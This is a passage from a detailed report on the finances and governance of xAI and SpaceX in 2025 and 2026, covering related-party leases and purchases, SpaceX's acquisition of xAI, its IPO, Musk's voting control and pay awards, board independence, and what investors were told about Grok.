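| SpaceX | xAI | Preferred shares | 0 | about 2,000 | 0 |
| Tesla | xAI, then SpaceX | Shares | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

The batteries are Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container. xAI uses them for backup power and to steady the supply when thousands of chips start or stop working at once. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Tesla recorded $430 million in Megapack sales to xAI in 2025, at a cost to Tesla of $285 million. SpaceX's figure is higher, at $506 million, probably because the two companies record purchases at different times.

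By Tesla's figures, it kept 34% of the price after costs, compared with about 30% across its energy business. Tesla's shareholders therefore have little reason to think xAI got a discount. xAI's investors might worry that it overpaid, but Musk would have lost about $37 on every $100 of overpayment, because he owned about half of xAI and only 13% of Tesla.

SpaceX's purchase of $131 million worth of Cybertrucks in 2025 is harder to explain. It paid Tesla's list price, which then ranged from about $70,000 to $115,000, so it bought between 1,100 and 1,900 trucks. Tesla was selling only about 20,000 a year in the United States, and a customer ordering that many slow-selling trucks would normally ask for a discount. The purchase helped sales of a disappointing model, but it was too small to matter much to a company with revenue of about $95 billion.

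SpaceX says that its own dealings with Tesla were on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would have offered. It gives no such assurance about xAI's battery purchases or about its largest related-party transactions, the leases from Valor.

### The Valor leases

Valor Equity Partners is the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gracias met Musk around 2000, lent him $1 million when Tesla was close to bankruptcy and later served as Tesla's lead independent director for eight years. He controls 4% of SpaceX's value through various funds, the largest disclosed stake after Musk's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Roytburg's figure of 7.3% counts only Class A shares.

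An xAI subsidiary called CTC signed three leases with Valor in just over six months.

| Signed | Total payments | Amount CTC borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $6.99 billion | about $5.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $6.63 billion | about $5.4 billion |
| April 2026 | $6.59 billion | not published |

The payments add up to $20.2 billion. CTC had paid $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026 and still owed $17.4 billion.

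Under the first two leases, CTC sold AI chips and related equipment to Valor for cash and rented them back. This worked much like a loan secured on the equipment, because CTC got money at once, kept using the equipment and paid rent over time. Accounting rules treat such a deal as a loan if the seller keeps most of the benefits and risks of ownership, and SpaceX recorded both leases as debt. Roytburg writes that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to treat them as normal leases, but the prospectus mentions no disagreement with the auditor.

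A guarantee changes who loses money if the tenant stops paying. Suppose the bakery rents an oven for $100 a year for five years, and a flour mill guarantees the rent. The bakery fails after two years with $300 still to pay, and the owner takes back the oven and sells it for $120. The mill pays the remaining $180, which the owner would have lost without the guarantee.

The oven's owner can therefore accept a lower rent, while the mill's shareholders take on a risk that costs them money only if the bakery fails. An unrelated company would usually charge a fee for such a guarantee. Guarantees matter more for AI chips than for ovens because newer chips quickly reduce the resale value of old ones.

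According to the prospectus, SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries" guarantees the Valor leases. Roytburg concludes that SpaceX itself must pay if xAI cannot, but whether it must depends on which company signed each guarantee. SpaceX's accounts for 2025 name X.AI Corp., the original xAI company, as the guarantor of some of CTC's obligations under the first lease. A guarantee from X.AI Corp. would give Valor a claim on the company that makes Grok, but not on Starlink's profits. If SpaceX has guaranteed all three leases, it could have to pay the $17.4 billion still owed, which is nearly four times the operating profit of its connectivity business in 2025.

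SpaceX doesn't publish the interest rates. CTC will pay about 31 cents in financing costs for every dollar it borrowed under the first lease, and 24 cents under the second. If both run for about five years, as the third does, the rates are between 9% and 13% a year. xAI was paying unrelated lenders 12.5%, so Valor does not appear to have overcharged it on the first two leases. It is less clear that the third was fairly priced, because SpaceX had borrowed from banks at a much lower rate the month before. But that bank loan was due within two years, and SpaceX may have wanted to spread the cost of the chips over the years it would use them.

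Two governance experts told Roytburg that the leases worried them. Nell Minow called them the worst related-party deal she had seen in four decades. Robert Willens, who teaches at Columbia Business School, noticed that SpaceX vouched for the terms of its Tesla contracts but not for the terms of the leases. He said that if CTC was paying too much, the excess could be a "disguised dividend" for Gracias.

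Valor probably has to pay most of the rent to lenders and other investors. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for a Valor fund's $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment. Nvidia had also invested in the fund. How much Valor keeps in fees and profit is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gracias received a favor.

Minow and Willens also thought it notable that SpaceX did not say whether Gracias had stayed out of its board's decisions on the leases. CTC signed the first two before SpaceX bought xAI, so SpaceX's directors had no formal role in approving them. But the question applies to a February change to the second lease, the April lease and any guarantee that SpaceX itself gave. SpaceX promised a written policy barring directors from voting on their own deals, but only once it had sold shares to the public.

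Musk had no obvious financial reason to want Valor to overcharge xAI, since he would have borne much of the cost. The leases show that xAI depended on a few people close to him for money it needed quickly.

### SpaceX and Tesla buy xAI shares

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX's later accounts support the figure, showing that it held about 54.7 million of xAI's Series D preferred shares, which would have cost $2.0 billion at the issue price of $36.56. Other investors paid the same price for the remaining 120 million shares in that series, which is fairly good evidence that SpaceX did not overpay.

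SpaceX also appears to have bought 11.8 million ordinary xAI shares for $600 million in 2025, or about $51 each, from a shareholder it does not name. The money went to the seller, so it did not help fund xAI.

In November 2025 xAI gave Musk a milestone award of its own. It had twelve parts, each worth 1% of xAI's value when he earned it, with valuation targets from $213 billion to $1.313 trillion. xAI also had to raise at least $2 billion from investors on the date it reached a target. The award gave Musk a personal interest in the share price in xAI's funding rounds, which usually set a private company's value. The January 2026 round valued xAI above the lowest target, but SpaceX canceled the award that March and replaced it with one in SpaceX shares.

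On January 16, ten weeks after its shareholders' inconclusive vote, Tesla agreed to buy $2 billion of xAI's Series E preferred shares in the January round, at $75.46 each. It disclosed the agreement in its quarterly letter to shareholders on January 28. Tesla said its terms matched those of the round's other investors. It argued that it was bringing AI into the physical world while xAI was building digital products such as Grok. The two companies also signed an agreement to explore joint projects.

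Musk told investors on the earnings call that Tesla was largely doing what shareholders had asked for, although the proposal had failed. The $2 billion was less than 5% of Tesla's cash and short-term investments.

Outside investors, including Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, were buying shares in the same round, which was the best protection Tesla's other shareholders had against overpaying. Their participation is weaker evidence of whether Tesla needed to invest at all. The companies could have signed an agreement on joint projects without the investment.

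### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, paying almost entirely in its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which also reported that employees were given the combined figure of $1.25 trillion in a memo. It was the largest acquisition on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, according to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*.

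Musk signed the announcement. As in xAI's takeover of X, he had a majority of the votes in both companies and could approve the deal for both. Neither company appears to have announced a committee of independent directors or a separate vote for the other shareholders. At least one SpaceX director, Gracias, had interests on both sides, because his firm had invested in xAI and was leasing it equipment.

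The sale closed the day Musk announced it, so nobody had time to ask a court to stop it. The speed was probably possible because American antitrust law generally exempts deals between companies in which the same person already holds at least half the votes. Tesla's far smaller investment did not qualify for the exemption because Musk holds only about a fifth of Tesla's votes. A regulatory waiting period delayed Tesla's purchase until March, and by then the xAI shares it had agreed to buy no longer existed.

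### The exchange ratio, and what became of Tesla's $2 billion

The deal valued an xAI share at $75.46 and a SpaceX share at $526.59. (Gerut mistakenly gives $526.59 as xAI's share price.) xAI shareholders therefore received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share (75.46 / 526.59) for each xAI share.

xAI's current and former workers could choose $75.46 in cash instead. SpaceX paid out $2.9 billion in cash and issued 443.4 million new shares, worth $233.5 billion at the deal price. Most of the remaining $13.6 billion of xAI's value probably consisted of employees' unexercised options and unvested shares, along with SpaceX's own holding, which it canceled.

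Tesla's right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX's Class A shares at the same ratio. In May SpaceX split each of its shares into five, without changing anyone's percentage stake.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| xAI shares that $2 billion would buy | $2,000,000,000 / $75.46 | 26,504,108 |
| SpaceX shares before the split | 26,504,108 × 0.1433, rounded up | 3,798,039 |
| SpaceX shares after the split | 3,798,039 × 5 | 18,990,195 |
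| Deal price after the split | $526.59 / 5 | $105.32 |
| Value at the deal price | 18,990,195 × $105.32 | $2.0 billion |

The result matches the 18,990,195 shares that SpaceX lists as Tesla's. At the deal price, those shares were worth what Tesla had paid, so Tesla neither gained nor lost money from the conversion itself.

Tesla had expected its $2 billion to buy 0.8% of an AI company. After the sale, it instead received about 0.16% of SpaceX, whose value lay mostly in rockets and satellite internet. At the deal's valuations, only about $400 million of Tesla's money was invested in xAI. Tesla's shareholders had been asked in November about investing in xAI, not in SpaceX. Tesla does not appear to have said whether its directors knew in January that a sale was coming.

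### Was $250 billion a fair price?

xAI's shareholders received 20% of the combined company. The strongest evidence for that price is that SpaceX paid $75.46 a share, exactly what investors had paid in the funding round a few weeks earlier. KSL gives xAI's previous valuation as $230 billion, and the $20 billion of new money from the round accounts for the difference.

The comparison slightly overstates the value of xAI's ordinary shares, including Musk's. Their owners received the same price as preferred shareholders, although they had no right to be repaid first. Many of the round's investors also had money in Musk's other companies, and some may have expected SpaceX to buy xAI.

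A fair split also depended on what SpaceX was worth. Its latest sale of employees' and investors' shares had valued it at $800 billion, KSL reported. At that value, a fair share for xAI's shareholders would have been 23.8% of the combined company. But SpaceX was already planning a public share sale that could value it at more than $1.5 trillion. If SpaceX was worth $1.5 trillion without xAI, a fair share would have been 14.3%. The deal gave xAI's shareholders a share between those two figures, so it isn't clear which side did better.

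Revenue is another rough check on the price. In 2025 the AI business brought in 17% of the combined revenue, close to the 20% of the combined company that its owners received. But its revenue was growing by 22% a year while Starlink's grew by half, and it was making large losses. The $250 billion SpaceX paid was 78 times the AI business's 2025 revenue. In October 2025, investors had valued OpenAI at $500 billion, about 38 times its revenue for that year.

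Musk had little to gain from a high price for xAI. Forbes estimated that he owned 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI before the deal. On those figures, he gained only $700 million for every $10 billion in value that moved from SpaceX's owners to xAI's, a small sum compared with his fortune of about $800 billion. The price mattered far more to investors who held shares in only one of the companies.

### A rescue, or a plan for data centers in orbit

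Critics objected less to the price than to SpaceX buying xAI at all. SpaceX was a successful business with few serious competitors, while xAI had strong rivals and billions of dollars of debt, and regulators were investigating Grok's sexual images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) made this case two days after the deal. The acquisition resembled Tesla's purchase of the indebted SolarCity a decade earlier.

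The AI business as a whole had $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, nearly all of it from advertisers, subscribers and companies that licensed X's data. That figure excludes anything that SpaceX, X and xAI paid one another, and only about $6 million of it came from Tesla. Bloomberg Law also wrote that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses, which doesn't fit these figures but may be true of Grok on its own.

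The criticism about debt is better supported. Taking over xAI's borrowings put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit agreement, and its banks had to waive the breach. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used most of it to repay $17.5 billion that X and xAI owed, along with $1.2 billion in early repayment penalties. The old loans cost about 9.5% to 12.5% a year and the new one costs roughly 5%, which should save SpaceX about $900 million a year.

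The banks charged less because SpaceX now owed the money. If Grok fails, the lenders can seek repayment from Starlink's profits, and SpaceX's shareholders bear the loss. SpaceX would have reported an operating profit of $3.8 billion for 2025 without the AI business, but the combined company lost $2.6 billion.

Musk defended the purchase as a way to put data centers in space. He argued that Earth could not supply enough electricity for AI even in the near term, and that satellites could use almost constant sunlight instead. He expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. SpaceX has the rockets to launch the satellites, and Starlink could carry their data. Gerut called the idea unproven and pointed out that Musk did not mention Grok in his announcement.

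Even if orbital data centers work, SpaceX did not need to own xAI to launch them. It already launches satellites for other companies, including some of Starlink's competitors, and could have sold xAI the same service. Common ownership would spare the two from negotiating over every satellite, which is an advantage when neither knows what the technology will cost. But that advantage would not bring in money for years, and xAI needed billions of dollars a month right away. The need for cash explains the timing of the deal better than the plan for orbital data centers does.

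The two explanations are compatible. SpaceX's investors might have been willing to cover Grok's losses in return for a share in a large AI company, and a story about AI would make a public share sale easier. xAI also found another use for its data centers when it later rented computers to rivals.

### Who pays for a mistake at xAI

With the purchase, SpaceX also took on the cost of xAI's safety decisions, including past ones. In December 2025, the European Commission had fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, advertising records and treatment of researchers, in a decision that also named xAI and Musk. The companies and Musk are challenging the decision in court. The first lawsuits over Grok's images were also under way, and seven weeks after the purchase Baltimore named SpaceX as a defendant in its own lawsuit.

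Suppose a penalty over Grok costs xAI $1 billion. Using Forbes' estimates of Musk's stakes, the loss would fall as follows:

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | $490 million | $434 million |
| xAI's other owners | $510 million | $102 million |
| SpaceX's other owners | almost nothing | $464 million |

Musk's own share of the cost fell by only about a tenth, so the purchase barely changed his financial reasons to be careful with Grok. It changed more for xAI's outside investors, who had presumably considered the risks of an AI company. They passed four fifths of their cost to people who had invested in rockets and satellite internet. SpaceX's investors knew less about AI safety, but they had more to lose from a scandal, including SpaceX's government contracts, and they could not outvote Musk.

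### The co-founders leave

Four of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk left before SpaceX bought the company. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in early 2025. Igor Babuschkin, who led the research team, resigned in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease.

The other seven left within two months of the sale. A week after the deal, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures about a day apart. Toby Pohlen followed later in February. Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen had left by the end of March, according to press reports. Ba is the supervisor whom Devin Kim later accused of ignoring Musk's instructions on safety testing.

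Musk said in February that he was reorganizing xAI and had parted with some people as a result. A month later he wrote that xAI had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. His comments suggest that he pushed some of the founders out, though several of them thanked him publicly. The sale had also made leaving easier, because the founders could now exchange their xAI shares, which had been hard to sell, for cash or for stock in a company that was about to go public.

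xAI's senior managers had been changing for months. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X in July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, without giving a reason. xAI's finance chief, Mike Liberatore, left that month after only a few months in the job, and its general counsel, Robert Keele, left in August. Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker who had advised Musk on buying Twitter, became finance chief in October.

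Nothing published shows that any of the seven founders left over safety. But their large shareholdings, technical knowledge and years of experience with Musk made them better placed than most employees to argue against a risky release. After they left, Musk was the only founder still at the company. According to SpaceX's accounts, he decides, as chief executive, how to divide its resources between rockets, Starlink and AI. A manager who wanted more money or time to test Grok would now be competing for it with rockets and Starlink.

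## June 2026: the SpaceX share sale and Musk's voting control

SpaceX shares began trading on June 12, 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. SpaceX sold 638.9 million new Class A shares and raised $85.7 billion. The buyers received 4.8% of the company's shares and 1.0% of its votes.

Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the sale that SpaceX had already committed more than three quarters of the expected proceeds to debts involving Valor, X and xAI's investors and to buying radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar. That left less than $18 billion for new AI projects.

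### Counting Musk's votes

Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Weigh Dual-Class IPO Shares to Empower Musk* (2026) reported that in February 2026 SpaceX was considering a listing with two classes of shares, as Musk had once suggested for Tesla. SpaceX could still create the two classes because, unlike Tesla, it was not yet public.

SpaceX published Musk's holdings as of May 1 in its prospectus. In millions, the count works like this:

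| | Shares | Votes per share | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's Class A | 849.5 | 1 | 849.5 |
| Musk's Class B, including 350 million options | 5,569.1 | 10 | 55,690.5 |
| **Musk's total** | | | **56,540.0** |
| All Class A | 6,932.5 | 1 | 6,932.5 |
| All Class B, including Musk's 350 million options | 5,952.8 | 10 | 59,527.9 |
| **Everyone's total** | | | **66,460.4** |

Dividing Musk's 56,540.0 million votes by the total of 66,460.4 million gives him 85.1%. His options count in both figures because exercising them would create new shares, raising his votes and the total by 3.5 billion each. Counting them only in his votes would give 89.8%.

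Musk's Class B holding also includes 1,302 million shares that he has not earned but can already vote. His economic stake should exclude those shares and the options, since he may never own them. That leaves him with 4,766 million of 11,233 million shares, or 42.4% of the company's value before the sale.

| What counts as Musk's | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, with options and unearned shares | 85.1% | 84.3% |
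| Votes, without options | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Votes, without unearned shares | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Votes, without either | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| Economic stake, without either | 42.4% | 40.1% |

The second column adds the 638.9 million shares that SpaceX sold. The prospectus gives 84.4% instead of 84.3% because it was based on a slightly smaller sale.

Press reports gave several other figures, most of which differ only in what they count. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk's votes at 79% and his equity at 42%. These figures probably leave out the options and the unearned shares. Fortune's 82.4% figure appears to leave out only the options, and it uses a share count in which other people hold about 93 million more Class B shares.

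A filing in August put Musk's stake in SpaceX at 48.4% on June 30, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). This is higher than his economic stake because it includes the options and the unearned shares. The filing lists almost exactly the same holdings as the prospectus, so he had not bought or sold a significant number of shares.

SpaceX has since used its stock to buy Cursor, an AI coding company, for $60 billion. 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the purchase reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than one percentage point. At the August share price of about $140, SpaceX would have issued about 430 million shares. That would reduce his share of the votes by about half a percentage point and bring his economic stake down to about 39%.

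Musk could keep control even after many more such purchases. SpaceX's charter allows it to issue 36.1 billion Class A shares, nearly five times as many as it had after the sale. If it issued them all and Musk sold nothing, he would still have about 58% of the votes and an economic stake of about 12%.

### A million people on Mars

Musk's 1,302 million unearned shares come from two milestone awards.

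| | Mars award | Data-center award |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | January 13, 2026 | March 23, 2026 |
| Class B shares | 1 billion in 15 parts | 302 million in 12 parts |
| Market value needed | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion |
| Also needed for every part | A permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants | Data centers off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute per year |
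| Value at the top step | about $570 billion | about $150 billion |

The last row assumes the number of SpaceX shares stays at its June level. Unlike Musk's 2025 Tesla award, neither award deducts a starting price, so he would receive the full value of the shares before tax.

SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026) for the Mars shares originally set market value steps from $400 billion to $6 trillion. Buying xAI enlarged SpaceX by 25%, and SpaceX then raised each step by the same proportion.

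SpaceX measures its market value at the close of a single trading day, so a brief peak counts, whereas Tesla uses six-month and 30-day averages. SpaceX's value passed $2 trillion soon after the listing, and its shares then fell nearly 33% by the end of July. Musk may already have met four of the Mars award's fifteen market value steps, although the board has to certify them and he earns nothing without the colony.

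Fortune (2026) estimated that the colony is between several decades and forever away, and cited Paul Sutter, a research scientist at Johns Hopkins University and NASA adviser, who wrote that Musk's schedule does not correspond to a real plan. Musk, who turned 55 in June 2026, will probably never own these shares, because he must still be working for SpaceX when the board certifies that it has met the conditions.

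Musk could vote all one billion shares from the day of the grant. The agreement has no deadline, so he keeps the votes as long as he stays at SpaceX, whether or not anyone goes to Mars. If SpaceX pays a cash dividend, he will receive extra restricted shares instead, each with ten votes. At Tesla, by contrast, he cannot vote his unearned shares.

These votes make little difference today, since Musk would have about 80% without them, but they would matter a great deal if he sold stock. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk would lose ten votes and the buyer would gain one for each share sold. If he sold 3.8 billion of the 3.9 billion Class B shares he already owns, he would have 8% of the company's value but 51% of the votes because of the unearned shares. Without the two awards, he would need a stake of about 18% to keep the same majority.

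The award, which does not pay Musk until he colonizes Mars, also lets him cash in most of his fortune without giving up control, though he may not intend to sell on that scale.

### From xAI's award to data centers in space

The data-center award began as the milestone award that xAI gave Musk on November 26, 2025. SpaceX took over and converted the award when it bought xAI. Because xAI made up a fifth of the combined company, SpaceX multiplied each valuation target by five and reduced the share Musk would earn at each one from 1% to 0.20% of SpaceX. The targets now run from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion.

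xAI had already passed the lowest step before the sale, and Musk received 25.2 million Class A shares for it. They were worth $2.65 billion at the price SpaceX used in the deal, though he still had to stay with the company for a time to keep them. On March 23 he gave up those shares and the rest of the award in exchange for 302 million restricted Class B shares, according to SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026) for the data-center shares.

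| | Award converted from xAI | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.20% of SpaceX at each step | 25.2 million at each step |
| Votes per share | 1 | 10 |
| When Musk can vote them | After he reaches a step | Immediately |
| Conditions besides continued work | Market value | Market value and data centers off Earth |

The exchange looks bad for Musk financially, because he gave up $2.65 billion of stock that he had nearly secured and accepted a difficult new condition on all the rest. But it took him from 25 million votes to 3.0 billion. SpaceX has not published its reasoning. It may have wanted to give Musk more votes, to avoid listing with an award that would pay its chief executive billions of dollars simply because the company's value rose, or both.

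The difficulty of the new condition depends on what "100 terawatts of compute per year" means. A terawatt is already a rate of energy use, so "per year" does not fit. If the phrase refers to data centers that draw 100 terawatts, Musk would need to put enough of them in space to use nearly 30 times as much electricity as the world now does on average. It could also mean launching that much new capacity every year, which is harder still. If it means 100 terawatt-hours of energy over a year, about 11 gigawatts would be enough. That is roughly one nine-thousandth of 100 terawatts, and the AI industry already plans data centers on that scale on Earth.

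SpaceX's directors decide which meaning applies, and under the agreement their interpretation is final and binding on everyone. SpaceX aims to start deploying AI data centers in orbit in 2028, so the directors might have to decide while Musk is still running the company.

### No safety conditions in either award

Both agreements depend only on market value, one engineering goal and Musk's continued work. Neither includes terms on AI model testing, harm to users, regulatory fines or accidents. Musk could earn all the data-center shares even after a serious failure at xAI, if SpaceX's market value reached the required levels at some point.

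The directors would find it hard to add a safety condition later, because any amendment that hurts Musk's rights needs his written consent. SpaceX can reclaim shares under its general policy for clawing back executive pay, but that policy may not treat Musk worse than other executives except where the law or the stock exchange requires it. The clawback rules they require cover pay based on incorrect financial statements.

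The data-center award does reward Musk for building more computing capacity, which could draw his attention and SpaceX's money towards AI. It gives him no comparable reward for using that capacity carefully. Neither award is likely to influence a decision about a particular version of Grok, because the non-financial conditions are far from being met. The shares Musk already owns matter much more. At $140 a share, a 1% change in SpaceX's price is worth about $6.7 billion to him. He therefore loses a lot if investors think a scandal at xAI will hurt the company, and gains a lot if they like a fast release.

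AI is also central to what SpaceX has told investors about its future. The company estimates its potential markets at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion in AI, Fortune reported. An investor who accepts those figures will care more about how quickly xAI grows than about any fine risked so far because of Grok.

### What the votes secure

SpaceX's charter reserves 51% of board seats, rounded up, for directors elected only by Class B holders. On a board of eight, that is five seats. All shareholders elect the other three together. Musk has most of the votes in both elections, so for now he chooses every director. He can also remove any of them at any time without giving a reason.

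The separate Class B vote would become important if Musk lost his overall majority. It continues as long as any Class B share exists, so in theory a person who owned the last one could choose five of the eight directors.

Only the holders of a majority of Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds about 93% of those shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his agreement, even if the other seven directors all vote to do so. Tesla's board can dismiss him, which is one of the limits on his power there. Class B holders must also approve certain mergers and sales, and any change to their own rights.

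Because Musk has more than half of the votes for directors, SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq rules. It doesn't need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent committee to set executive pay and nominate new directors. It must still have an independent audit committee, which oversees its accounts. Independence under these rules depends mainly on a director's financial and family ties to the company, so an old friend of Musk can qualify.

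### The directors

All seven of the other directors work for Musk or come from firms that have invested in his companies.

| Director | Connection | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Tesla director since 2007; his firm invested early in Tesla and SpaceX | Pay and nominations (chair) |
| Antonio Gracias | Friend of Musk; former Tesla director; runs Valor | Pay and nominations |
| Luke Nosek | Worked with Musk at PayPal; his firm, Gigafund, invests heavily in SpaceX | Pay and nominations |
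| Randy Glein | Partner at DFJ Growth, a longtime SpaceX investor | Audit (chair) |
| Steve Jurvetson | Early investor in SpaceX and Tesla; former Tesla director | Audit |
| Donald Harrison | Executive at Google, a SpaceX shareholder since 2015 | None |
| Gwynne Shotwell | SpaceX's president; Musk has historically set her salary | None |

Such ties are normal at a company built with venture capital. These investors have a lot of money in SpaceX, know the business well, and would lose money if Musk ran it badly. But they have also made fortunes by trusting his judgment, and their firms may want to invest in his next company.

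When Chancellor McCormick canceled Musk's 2018 award at Tesla, she found that two of these directors, Ehrenpreis and Gracias, were too close to him. Both had helped negotiate the award, and Gracias regularly went on vacation with Musk's family. A higher court has since restored the award. Both men now sit on the SpaceX committee that will oversee Musk's pay. SpaceX had no such committee when it made the Mars and data-center awards, and the full board decided his pay.

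The audit committee reviews related-party transactions above $120,000 and can reject them. A member with a personal interest in a deal may not discuss it or vote on it. If xAI wanted another lease from Valor or more batteries from Tesla, Glein and Jurvetson would have to consider it. This is an improvement on the deals of 2025 and early 2026, but Musk can remove both men. The policy also treats executives' pay as approved in advance, so the committee would not examine a new award for Musk.

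The policy cannot stop Musk from taking a business elsewhere, because the waiver in SpaceX's charter lets him compete with the company. If he started another AI company and hired Grok's engineers, SpaceX's shareholders would have a much weaker case than the Tesla shareholders who sued him over xAI. SpaceX's shareholders could still object if he used SpaceX's money or confidential information.

The waiver is defensible, since Musk already ran Tesla and several smaller companies when the investors bought their shares. Without it, almost any new robot or chip could lead to a dispute over which company was entitled to develop it. But the waiver also means that SpaceX's shareholders, who own xAI's present business, have no assurance of owning the next business Musk starts.

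Neither of the two committees is dedicated to AI safety. The board can give the audit committee extra tasks, so it could ask Glein and Jurvetson to review Grok's test results, but their main job is accounting. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a model's release over safety concerns. A similar committee at SpaceX would have limited power against a chief executive who can replace its members. It could still require managers to write down their reasons for releasing a model, which would help show who approved the release and what they knew.

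### The pension funds' objections

On May 13, 2026, a week before SpaceX made its prospectus public, the heads of three large American public pension systems wrote to Musk and two other executives. They were Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller; Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller; and Marcie Frost, chief executive of CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees. In their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (2026), they noted that their funds manage more than $1 trillion.

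They were responding to press reports about the planned rules, which they called "novel and extreme", according to Reuters (2026). In its press release, the NYC Comptroller (2026) described the structure as the "most management-favorable" ever brought to American public markets at such a scale. The investment newsletter capefearadvisors, in *The Letter Before the S-1*, lists six objections:

- Musk's shares with extra votes
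- the rule that he can be removed only with his own consent
- controlled-company status
- mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims
- a 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits
- SpaceX's deals with Musk's other companies

The funds wanted one vote per share and a chairman other than the chief executive, according to Longport's *Elon Musk Accused Of Building 'Most Management-Favorable' IPO Structure At SpaceX*.

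One vote per share would have changed less than the funds might have hoped. Musk would have held about 46% of the votes after the sale, counting the unearned shares. Many small shareholders never vote, and if 80% of the other shares were voted, he would still win with 52% even if all of them went against him. He could lose if nearly all the other shares were voted against him, as might happen after a disaster, but under the actual rules he would win even then.

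The limits on lawsuits may matter more in practice, because investors who cannot outvote a controlling shareholder usually have to rely on the courts. A 3% stake was worth about $54 billion at the $1.8 trillion valuation SpaceX sought. The three pension systems together would have to put about 5% of all their money into one stock to hold a stake that large.

Arbitration replaces a public trial with a private hearing, usually without a right to appeal on the merits. American regulators had long discouraged companies from imposing it on shareholders, but the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its opposition in September 2025. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal messages, which can add a lot to a company's own account, as the emails about Nvidia's chips did. In arbitration, messages about a decision by xAI to release Grok might never become public.

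Levine told Bloomberg (2026) that he received no reply to the letter. The rules gave some investors who emphasize governance a reason not to buy shares. Bloomberg cited AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with $25 billion in assets, as an example. The absence of these investors made no visible difference, since investors had already asked for more shares than SpaceX was offering.

### The case for founder control

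That demand is an argument for Musk's voting control. SpaceX disclosed its voting rules before anyone paid, and investors who disliked them could refuse to buy or offer less. On this view, the people who bought shares were paying for Musk's judgment and would have been foolish to insist on the power to overrule it. The argument is weaker for index funds, which have to own SpaceX once their index includes it.

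Musk's record supports the case for his voting control. SpaceX spent years on reusable rockets and then on Starlink. Many experts doubted both projects, but both succeeded. A public company with impatient shareholders might have stopped after a few explosions. The case is even clearer for Mars, because most investors would gain nothing from a colony within their lifetimes, and a chief executive they could dismiss would have trouble spending their money on one.

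Musk's economic stake is also unusually large for a founder with special shares. He bears about $40 of every $100 that SpaceX loses, whereas Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with roughly 13% of its shares. Bebchuk and colleagues warned of a conflict in which a controller bears little of the loss from his own bad decisions. Musk's stake makes that conflict much weaker at SpaceX today than his voting power alone would suggest. The conflict could grow, because the charter and the awards allow him to keep control with a far smaller stake.

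Founder control could help safety. If Musk decided to hold back a new version of Grok for six months, shareholders could not force him to release it or replace him with someone more eager to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that an AI company needs some protection from investors who want faster profits, but they give part of that protective power to people other than the chief executive, while at SpaceX Musk holds all of it. The same rules would prevent anyone from stopping him if he released a model that his own staff considered unsafe, and the funds' complaint about removal is strongest in that case.

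Semafor contrasted this with Tesla, where Musk had complained that he had too little say but still wanted the other shareholders to be able to overrule him. He accepted no such limit at SpaceX, which now owns his main AI company.

### What share buyers had to be told about Grok

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its main risks and its significant legal proceedings. Investors who buy in the offering can claim compensation for an important omission or false statement, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

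SpaceX had many investigations and lawsuits over Grok's sexual images to disclose. Devin Kim sued over his dismissal six days after SpaceX filed the amended prospectus with the ownership figures above, so that version could not have included his lawsuit. By then, some investors had probably decided how many shares to order.

Disclosure rules protect the people who buy shares. A company must consider whether a reasonable investor would want to know about a problem. At a company worth $1.8 trillion, a risk can be serious for the public but too small to matter to investors. If a fake image of a child caused a family a year of distress and led to a $1 million settlement, the settlement would equal less than one ten-thousandth of 1% of SpaceX's value. Investors would have more reason to care about a ban on Grok in Europe or the loss of a government contract.

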